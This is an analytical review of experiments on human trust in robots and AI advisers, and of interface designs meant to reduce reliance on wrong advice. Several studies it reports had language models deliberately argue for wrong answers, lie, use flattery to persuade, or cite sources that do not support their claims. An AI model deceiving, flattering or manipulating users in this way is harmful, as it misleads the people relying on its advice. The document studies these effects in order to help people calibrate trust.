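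The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. But the volunteers may instead have trusted the people who ran the building. The robot's label implied that somebody had put it there for fires, and a visitor could reasonably assume that they had programmed the exits correctly, even if the robot was bad at finding conference rooms. Or the volunteers may have trusted the experimenters, since someone who suspects that a university has staged a fire has little reason to fear a wrong turn. A cardboard arrow with the same label would have been a useful control.

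Urgency may also have mattered. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024), one of the 2016 researchers, still maintained that people tend to overtrust robots, and said that fight-or-flight instincts may influence their decisions.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people comply with a faulty robot when there is no emergency. Its 40 participants met a home robot that either worked properly or malfunctioned. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they complied. Compliance depended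 more on whether they could undo the effects of what it asked.

If half of the participants met the faulty robot, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large drop in compliance, such as from 90% to 55%. The participants were also taking part in someone else's experiment, and may have assumed that the researchers could do without the plant.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

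Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on advice given in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped.

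In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers measured how often participants adopted the adviser's answer instead. Participants in every group, including the most trusting ones, had read a disclaimer saying that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

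The first experiment (123 students) gave participants the correct answer after each conversation. The second (128 students) was the same but gave no feedback. Both ended with a question the participant was unsure about.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have conversations or read one-line hints. Each student's last question was the one they were most confidently right about, so the adviser's last piece of advice was always wrong. The table shows the results for the students who had conversations.

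| Last question | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the always-right adviser much more than the always-wrong one. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four had as much influence as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance.)

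The bottom two rows give only rates of following wrong advice, called *b* in the accuracy formula. The 67% therefore means that two-thirds of the people abandoned a right answer they had been almost certain of, though they had good reason to trust an adviser that had never been wrong before. Lower trust would have helped them here, but it would have hurt them if the adviser had been right again.

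The first experiment measured both rates, because the adviser's last answer was right for about half of the participants. Participants followed that answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. With right and wrong advice equally common, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 47%. This matches the accuracy Jones and colleagues report and is slightly lower than the participants' 51% before they talked to the adviser.

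Even with feedback, people did not reject the always-wrong adviser when they were unsure of their own answer. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Given how little confidence they had, they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, so the adviser's influence was smaller than 61% suggests but still detectable.

This may help explain why people followed the robot in the fire. Someone who doesn't know the building isn't confident about the way out, so following a guide with a bad record may still seem better than guessing.

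Participants also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. Those given the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the model was following instructions to mislead them.

### Does trust start high?

People tended to follow the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, a language model won 83% of the disagreements in the first conversation, when participants knew nothing about its record. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success rate fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations as feedback accumulated. In the second, which had no feedback, success rates did not change systematically.

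There is strong evidence that people trust language models less after learning of their errors. The researchers conclude that trust is lost rather than gained, but the third experiment suggests that it can also rise. Among participants who were sure of their own answer, feedback raised the influence of the always-right adviser from 38% to 67% and lowered that of the always-wrong one from 48% to 21%, so the rise was at least as large as the fall. Trust may have seemed unable to rise in the other experiments because it was already close to the maximum.

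The researchers' choice of questions may explain why feedback had such large effects. Each participant had got two of the four early questions right and two wrong. The always-right adviser therefore disagreed with participants only when they were wrong, and participants who got feedback learned that they had lost every disagreement. The always-wrong adviser disagreed only when they were right, so with feedback they learned that they had won every one. The last conversation was also a disagreement, so participants may have applied what they had learned to it.

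Without feedback, she could only compare the adviser's answers with her own. If she is right with probability *p* and the adviser is right with probability *q*, independently of her, then on two-option questions they agree with probability:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When *p* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever the value of *q*, so someone who is right half the time will agree with a good adviser as often as with a bad one. But someone who is right 80% of the time will agree in 74% of cases with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and in only 26% of cases with one who is right 10% of the time.

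Earlier research found that people could sometimes judge human advisers without feedback, and Jones and colleagues suggest that their own experiment removed some of the clues those people had used. Users who know a subject well would have more clues for judging advice.

### Noticing a false claim without distrusting the adviser

Participants were more likely to accept the adviser's claims when they were true. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Although these people rejected about half of its false claims, they did not become more sceptical of it in the last conversation.

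In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback correctly estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This would make sense, because without feedback they couldn't be sure whether they or the adviser was wrong when they disagreed.

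True claims had much of an advantage over false ones only when participants were confident in their first answer. This comparison covers conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the advice was independent of the adviser's record. With participants who were 50% confident, language models were only about 1 percentage point more successful when they argued for the truth. With participants who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead.

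However, people's confidence in their own answers is poor protection against an agent's errors. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of these confident answers were wrong.

The advantage also appeared only in conversation, perhaps because discussion can expose a contradiction. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but some advisers had to argue for day 5. The model gave up in 54% of those conversations. That kind of help may not last, since GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in 702 conversations. (The researchers had removed the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes given up on the questions that remained.)

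### Human advisers and one-line hints

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, they ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When they and the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

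Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in language models than in humans, but the word "trust" may mislead. The researchers called both the human and the model "an advisor" and didn't tell people which they had. Most people who talked to GPT-5 thought their adviser was an AI, but so did 53% of those who talked to a human. Among those who talked to a human, people followed the adviser about equally often whether they thought it was a human or an AI. The model's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote.

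The model wrote about four times as much per message as the human advisers, and it knew more. The advisers had no special expertise, and experts such as physics teachers might have done better. The advisers also had to argue against their own answer 48% of the time. Even when they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5% for the model.

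This may also explain why only the model benefited from a good record. Participants may have given human advisers little credit for being right for silly reasons. In the last conversation, participants followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

More persuasive advisers aren't always better for the user. In the last conversation, participants followed GPT-5 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. They followed humans 65% and 33% of the time. Because the adviser always disagreed, these are rates of switching to its answer, and the formula gives their accuracy in such disagreements:

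| Share of disagreements in which the adviser is right | Accuracy with GPT-5 | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 66% |
| 80% | 70% | 65% |

When the adviser was right half the time, people did better with the less persuasive human than with the model, because they were better at rejecting wrong advice. At the rates at which people followed each adviser, the model becomes the better adviser once it is right in about 70% of disagreements. This estimate is rough, because the difference in how much being right helped the model and the humans persuade people could be due to chance. It also assumes that people keep following advice at the same rates, though they would presumably adjust if they got feedback.

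The third experiment used hints to test whether people need a conversation to learn from an adviser's record. Each hint only named one answer as correct. With feedback, participants followed a wrong hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

So people also learned from the record of a source that offered no arguments and built no rapport. They may have treated it like a gauge, trusting it according to whether its past readings were correct. Conversation mainly made the adviser more persuasive overall. It succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for hints. After four known errors, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded 21% of people in conversation, compared with 6% through hints, perhaps because a good argument can distract people from a bad record.

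### Flattery and careful thinking

Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the strongest link with success. After they accounted for the other strategies, its odds ratio was 1.83, which would mean a rise from a 50% success rate to about 65%.

An adviser might also flatter people because they have already started to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message and took account of how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery still predicted success, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it. An adviser also evidently doesn't need much flattery to be persuasive, since GPT-5 persuaded people very effectively while flattering them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

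Appeals to authority, by contrast, were associated with failure to persuade when the researchers analyzed them separately, but not when they analyzed all the strategies together. The models used these appeals more often with people who disagreed with them, so the association may only mean that those people were harder to persuade.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, each standard deviation increase in this trait was associated with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the adviser's success. This difference is small compared with the effect of feedback, which lowered the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 points in the third experiment. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

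### A quiz in which distrust grew without feedback

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that people became more resistant to a misleading model, even though they didn't learn the right answers until the end. In the main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz, some alone and the rest while chatting with a persuader, which was either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer them towards the right or wrong answer.

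The 50 most persuasive humans and the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader each received a £10 bonus.

| Persuader | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

These are rates of agreement, and many people would have chosen the same answers by themselves. Those who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82% right when it was truthful and 55% when it was deceptive. Claude was truthful about half the time, so they averaged about 69% overall, and its good and bad advice roughly cancelled out.

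The rate at which people followed Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. If the decline was steady, the rate went from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the last. Agreement with its right advice did not fall significantly, so people's distrust was close to calibrated. A second study found the same pattern with another model, DeepSeek v3.

However, some of that stability may have come from the questions, because people who already know the right answer will keep giving it even if they stop believing the adviser who recommends it.

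In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, their overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. If the first figure covers only the questions before this first happened, it would be higher almost by definition, because it would exclude the cases in which people confidently resisted. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed hardly any change (60.0% to 59.1%), so this exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

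People did not become more resistant to human persuaders over the ten questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident style may have backfired once people caught it making false claims. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the humans did, and those words were associated with greater persuasion overall. Another possibility is that the human persuaders had little influence to lose when they argued for wrong answers. People followed their wrong advice 35% of the time, and would have got about 30% of the questions wrong on their own.

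### Why did the two sets of experiments differ?

The stakes differed only slightly. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy, whereas quiz takers in the other study could win £10. But there were only 50 bonuses for about 700 people, so the average quiz taker with a persuader stood to gain about 70p. The chance of a bonus may have made people slightly more careful, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

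The task probably mattered more. Many of the quiz questions were easy, such as whether Orwell or Orchard wrote *1984*. Someone who remembers Orwell can tell that the adviser is wrong when it answers Orchard, even if the researchers don't confirm it. Jones and colleagues used much harder questions. Students did no better on them than a coin toss, and were often wrong even when they felt sure.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The decline in the quiz was slow enough that five conversations would have produced a drop of only about 6 percentage points. An experiment would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size near 50%. If people lost trust twice as fast in an adviser that was always wrong, it would still need about 250 per group. Only 97 people in the third experiment held conversations without feedback, which was enough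 to rule out an effect as large as the one feedback produced, but not a gradual loss of trust.

### How much evidence would users need?

Checking an adviser's answers easily exposes one that is always wrong, but real agents are usually right, which makes it harder to learn how far to trust them. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 70% of the time, and she can check every answer. A wrong answer is three times as likely at the lower accuracy, so each one triples the odds that the chatbot is the less accurate kind. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 7/9.

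If she checks ten answers and finds three wrong, the odds are 3³ × (7/9)⁷, or about 4.6 to 1, that she has the worse chatbot. To be 95% sure, she would need to check about twenty answers and find six wrong. If she found out the truth about only one answer in five, chosen at random, she would need about a hundred answers to be that sure.

Many tasks give people even less evidence of an agent's errors. A driver soon discovers that a robot has sent her down a dead end, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice about her pension may not find out for decades that it was bad. If she uses its advice on a job application and hears nothing back, the reason may be the advice, her experience or the other applicants. If it tells her how to make up with her sister, she will never learn how the conversation would have gone had she ignored it.

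## Experiments on interfaces that help users reject wrong advice

Users who never learn whether an agent's advice was right can't use its record to decide when to trust it. A designer could still help them when they read the advice, for example by making them think first, showing how sure the agent is, or linking to its sources. To avoid creating blanket distrust, such a measure has to reduce how often people follow wrong advice (*b*) by more than it reduces how often they follow right advice (*a*).

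### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* makes a person think when deciding instead of going with her first impression. The term comes from healthcare. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether forcing functions could stop people from relying too much on AI.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that helped them found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

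Each participant worked with two randomly chosen designs. In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for the first step, finding the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
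|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and nearly halved the harm from wrong suggestions. But they barely changed accuracy across all the meals.

The paper doesn't report how often people followed right suggestions, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If *x* is accuracy when the AI was right, for the ordinary designs 0.75*x* + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so *x* is about 72%. The same calculation for the forcing functions gives about 67%. Forcing functions therefore seem to have lowered *a* by about 5 points and *b* by 16. That is calibrated distrust, but right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small loss in accuracy on right suggestions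 cancelled most of the larger gain on wrong ones.

The benefit was also less clear for the whole decision, which included choosing the replacement. Overreliance on this measure fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish whether answering first works better than waiting.

These results are only a partial answer to the common objection that people dislike friction and will switch it off. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but were about as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance). However, they couldn't switch anything off, and they faced the delay for only a quarter of an hour. If each answer took an extra 30 seconds, someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day would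 spend ten more minutes waiting.

The people who benefited most from forcing functions may also be the first to switch them off. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing functions cut overreliance on the first step from 77% to 57%, but these participants liked them less than the ordinary designs. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant, and they liked both kinds of design equally.

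### Calibrated and blanket distrust in one experiment

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a newer forcing function with a disclaimer and with highlighting. They analysed responses from 397 people, who answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. Everyone answered each question before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so even the control group had one forcing function.

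The control group then saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers coloured the words the model had been least certain about. A fourth group got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

The first two columns of figures below show how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions, when it differed from their own. The last two use the accuracy formula to calculate how often they would make the right decision about the advice. (With five options, refusing wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right answer, so these are not accuracy scores.)

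| | Right advice followed (*a*) | Wrong advice followed (*b*) | Good decisions if the model is right in 50% of disagreements | Good decisions if it is right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 63.5% | 68% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 60.5% | 59% |

All three measures reduced overreliance. A researcher who looked only at *b* would conclude that hiding the answer and highlighting worked best.

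In 100 disagreements where the model is right 80 times, a person given plain advice would accept about 53 of the 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones. With highlighting, she would accept about 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so she would avoid three or four mistakes but reject about 11 more right answers. With the disclaimer, she would accept about 57 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which is better than plain advice on both counts.

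Highlighting lowered *b* slightly more than it lowered *a*, but this is close to what extra caution alone would produce. If a person with plain advice became cautious enough to follow only 52% of right advice, without getting better at telling right from wrong, she would follow about 42% of wrong advice. This assumes that her impressions of right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width. The highlighting group followed 38% of wrong advice. So most of the effect of highlighting was blanket distrust, and highlighting would help only if the model were wrong in more than 44% of disagreements.

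The disclaimer's success is surprising, since a larger experiment had found no effect of an advance warning on trust. One explanation is that logic questions contain everything a reader needs to check the answer, so someone who takes the reminder seriously can reread the passage and find the flaw in the model's argument.

But the result may also be a fluke. The rise in *a* from 66% to 71% could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues judged each measure by the ratio of *a* to *b*. Of their twelve comparisons across the two tasks, only the disclaimer's result on the logic questions fell below the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.04). Twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 46% of the time. These tests overlapped, so the figure for them is somewhat lower. The groups' final accuracy also didn't differ significantly.

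People can't check an estimate of how many beans are in a jar, because many of the beans are out of sight. None of the measures made people significantly better at choosing which advice to follow on this task. In the table, "following" advice means moving more than halfway towards it, and "good" advice is closer to the truth than the person's own first estimate.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
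|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% |
| Hidden answer | 45% | 45% |

The group with the hidden answer followed good and bad advice equally often, a textbook case of blanket distrust. They had to finish a calculation to find out what the model recommended, and many may have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. (The paper gives *p* = 0.17 for the fall from 80% to 45%, which looks like a misprint, since a drop that large in groups of about 100 people should be highly significant.)

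These results support the objection that users who can't check an answer gain little from a reminder to check it. They also show that effort alone isn't enough. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, people with the hidden answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice about the jars as people with plain advice, but did no better. Highlighting also slowed people down, while the disclaimer added almost no time.

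All three measures made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate. Bo and colleagues warn that the disclaimer, which their participants saw only four times, might stop working as people get used to it.

### Showing how sure the model is

Highlighting failed partly because a model can be uncertain about which word to use without being uncertain about the fact. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and Bo and colleagues coloured a word deep red if its probability was below about 37% (a natural logarithm below −1). A model might give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would have done just as well. The researchers had also asked the model for both right and wrong advice, so the colours may have been a poor guide to which advice was right.

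A better signal would be the model's confidence in its whole answer, expressed in words. The chatbot could write "The answer is B" when confidence is high and "I'm not sure, but I think it's B" when confidence is low.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a model's answers better when the wording of its explanations matches its confidence. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's confidence in the answers fitted the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did, and people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

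Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations raised people's confidence. Length is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, so a chatbot that writes long answers to everything could undo some of the benefit of careful wording.

The experiment measured what people believed about the answers, but not whether they acted on them. The researchers also applied the rule for matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence afterwards, to results they had already collected. Someone who talks every day to a chatbot that follows this rule might learn to interpret its hedges or to ignore them.

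One of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment showed participants the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and one with only an explanation.

Confidence signals can help users only to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), published scores for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

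To see what such scores mean for a user, suppose that a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges often enough to cover 15 of its 20 wrong answers. If its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, it will also hedge on some right answers:

| AUROC | Right answers with a hedge | Chance that a hedged answer is right | Chance that an unhedged answer is right |
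|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 17 of 80 | 53% | 93% |
| 0.70 | 38 of 80 | 72% | 89% |

With the weaker signal, a user who rejected every hedged answer would discard 38 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones, so users should check hedged answers before rejecting them.

But even a weak signal could make friction more worthwhile. In the meal experiment, forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points on wrong suggestions and lowered it by about 5 on right ones. If they had the same effects on this chatbot's users, applying them to all 100 answers would gain 3.8 right answers and lose 4. Applying them only to the hedged answers would gain about 2.9 and lose 0.9 with the stronger signal, or 1.9 with the weaker one. Users would also face the friction much less often.

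Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing functions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The calculation assumes that friction works equally well on every kind of error, which none of these experiments tested. Five wrong answers that the chatbot states confidently would still appear without friction, and users might come to take the absence of friction as a guarantee that an answer is right.

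### Explanations and sources

Explanations seem likely to reduce overreliance, because a bad argument should expose a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an AI called Theta that was right half of the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both, and some with neither.

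The last column of the table is a calculation from the paper's rates for an agent that is right more often than Theta.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed (*a*) | Wrong answers followed (*b*) | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the agent is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66% |
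| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 69% |

People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The researchers also didn't ask people for their own answers first, so these are only rates of agreement.

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. When Theta explained its answers, people rated how well it justified them at an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They found the explanations satisfying, but could barely use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

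In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Those who saw a neutral explanation with the AI's prediction followed the prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

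Sources did better. They raised *a* by about 6 points and lowered *b* by 10 compared with a bare answer. They added only about 11 seconds when the answer was right, and about 30 seconds when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people spent the extra time resolving conflicts between the answer and the sources.

This fits the idea that people need new evidence more than extra doubt. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Part of that gap may reflect differences between people who click and people who don't. Even after opening a relevant and mostly accurate source, people followed the wrong answer 63% of the time.

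The best design depends on how often the agent is right. Sources alone gave the highest accuracy in the experiment, but once the agent is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation helps more than it hurts. The explanation may therefore be worth keeping for an accurate chatbot, even though it makes wrong answers more convincing. Users also rated right answers as better justified when they came with both sources and an explanation (5.99 out of 7) than with sources alone (4.45).

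The experiment used real sources, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "legitimacy laundering" for retrieved documents lending authority to a conclusion they don't justify. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the ways chatbots mimic experts. Many users never click the links, so they can't tell a bad one from a good one. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that designers display the exact passage behind each claim, which would let users check it without clicking.

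An explanation can also expose an error if it contradicts itself. Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions like this. People followed those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

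That is a large drop, but the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right explanations contained a contradiction, so there is no matching figure for *a*. More than two-thirds of people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. Kim and colleagues propose software that detects and highlights contradictions. This would probably work better than highlighting improbable words, because a contradiction is a sign that something in the answer is false.

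Users can also try to check an answer by questioning the chatbot further. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and then had them repeat the questions with suggested prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, they reached the same answer as before. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source.

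### Explaining an agent's limits before people use it

Designers could also describe an agent's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. A description that tells people which answers to doubt should help more than a general disclaimer. For example, someone who knows that an app is unreliable on blurred photographs can take a sharper one.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on explainable AI (XAI) with 418 people in the UK. An AI judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma, and gave each photograph a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had most influenced its judgment. Participants rated how much they trusted 15 of these predictions and estimated their accuracy.

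Beforehand, the researchers gave each group a different introduction. One group saw no examples. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Demonstrating this weakness had only a small and inconsistent effect. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but it did not change their general trust in the system once the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. Ratings were similar whether people saw confident or unconfident examples.

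Ventura and colleagues conclude that the photographs people saw affected their calibration more than the introduction did. Each participant saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance. For trust ratings, the set of photographs explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction added about 3%.

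This comparison is misleading, because the AI's performance is part of the measure. Suppose that everyone gave an average rating of 70 and the AI was right 75% of the time in one set and 55% in another. The distance between rating and accuracy would be 5 points in the first set and 15 in the second, so the set would explain all of the variation even if nobody had noticed a difference. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. What people saw and what they learned beforehand therefore seem to have had similarly small effects on their trust.

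People also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because they got no feedback on which lesions were melanomas. They couldn't act on what they knew about the AI's weakness either, because they couldn't take a second photograph to see whether the prediction changed.

The experiment measured trust, not whether people followed the advice, so it gives no values for *a* or *b*. It also showed people examples of confident or unconfident predictions rather than actual mistakes. A stronger test would be to tell people about a weakness they can recognise, such as poor performance on blurred photographs, and measure whether they then reject more wrong advice on those while still accepting right advice on sharp ones.

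### Would these measures work on an agent that claims authority?

None of these experiments compared an agent that claims authority with one that doesn't. The meal AI was a list of suggestions, Kim and colleagues introduced Theta as a prototype, and Bo and colleagues didn't vary ChatGPT's persona. The results therefore apply to fairly modest advisers, and may not hold for a chatbot that speaks like a consultant or one that an employer has put in charge.

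Marusich and colleagues came closest, because they also asked a language model to write "persuasive" and "extremely persuasive" explanations. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between these and the neutral ones. With the "extremely persuasive" explanations, people followed the AI no more often and took much longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. But persuasive language isn't the same as a claim to authority, and the study didn't test any way of helping people resist it.

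Authority could weaken some of these measures more than others. A user who thinks of a chatbot as an expert may see no reason to open its sources. She might take a 30-second wait as a sign that it is working carefully and a disclaimer as professional modesty. But if she has to commit to her own answer first, she at least has something to compare with the chatbot's.

An experiment could test this by giving people either a plain or an authoritative adviser, with or without sources, and recording *a* and *b* for all four groups. With Theta, sources lowered *b* from 78% to 68%. If they did the same with a plain adviser, and authority halved the effect, the experiment would need about 2,400 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean at least 240 people per group if each person judged ten wrong answers, and more if each person's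 decisions tended to be similar.

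## Authority that users give to a deployed chatbot

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how much authority an agent would have, by putting a robot in charge or making a chatbot sound confident. Outside the laboratory, some users give a chatbot authority themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. (Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic and two are affiliated with the University of Toronto.) Some users called Claude "Master" or "guru", and others asked it for permission to go to sleep. Such cases were rare, but the study also gives reasons to worry that ordinary training could encourage a chatbot to accept such authority.

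### Rating conversations that no researcher read

The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one from "none" to "severe" on seven scales and described the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases in the summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not their exact words.

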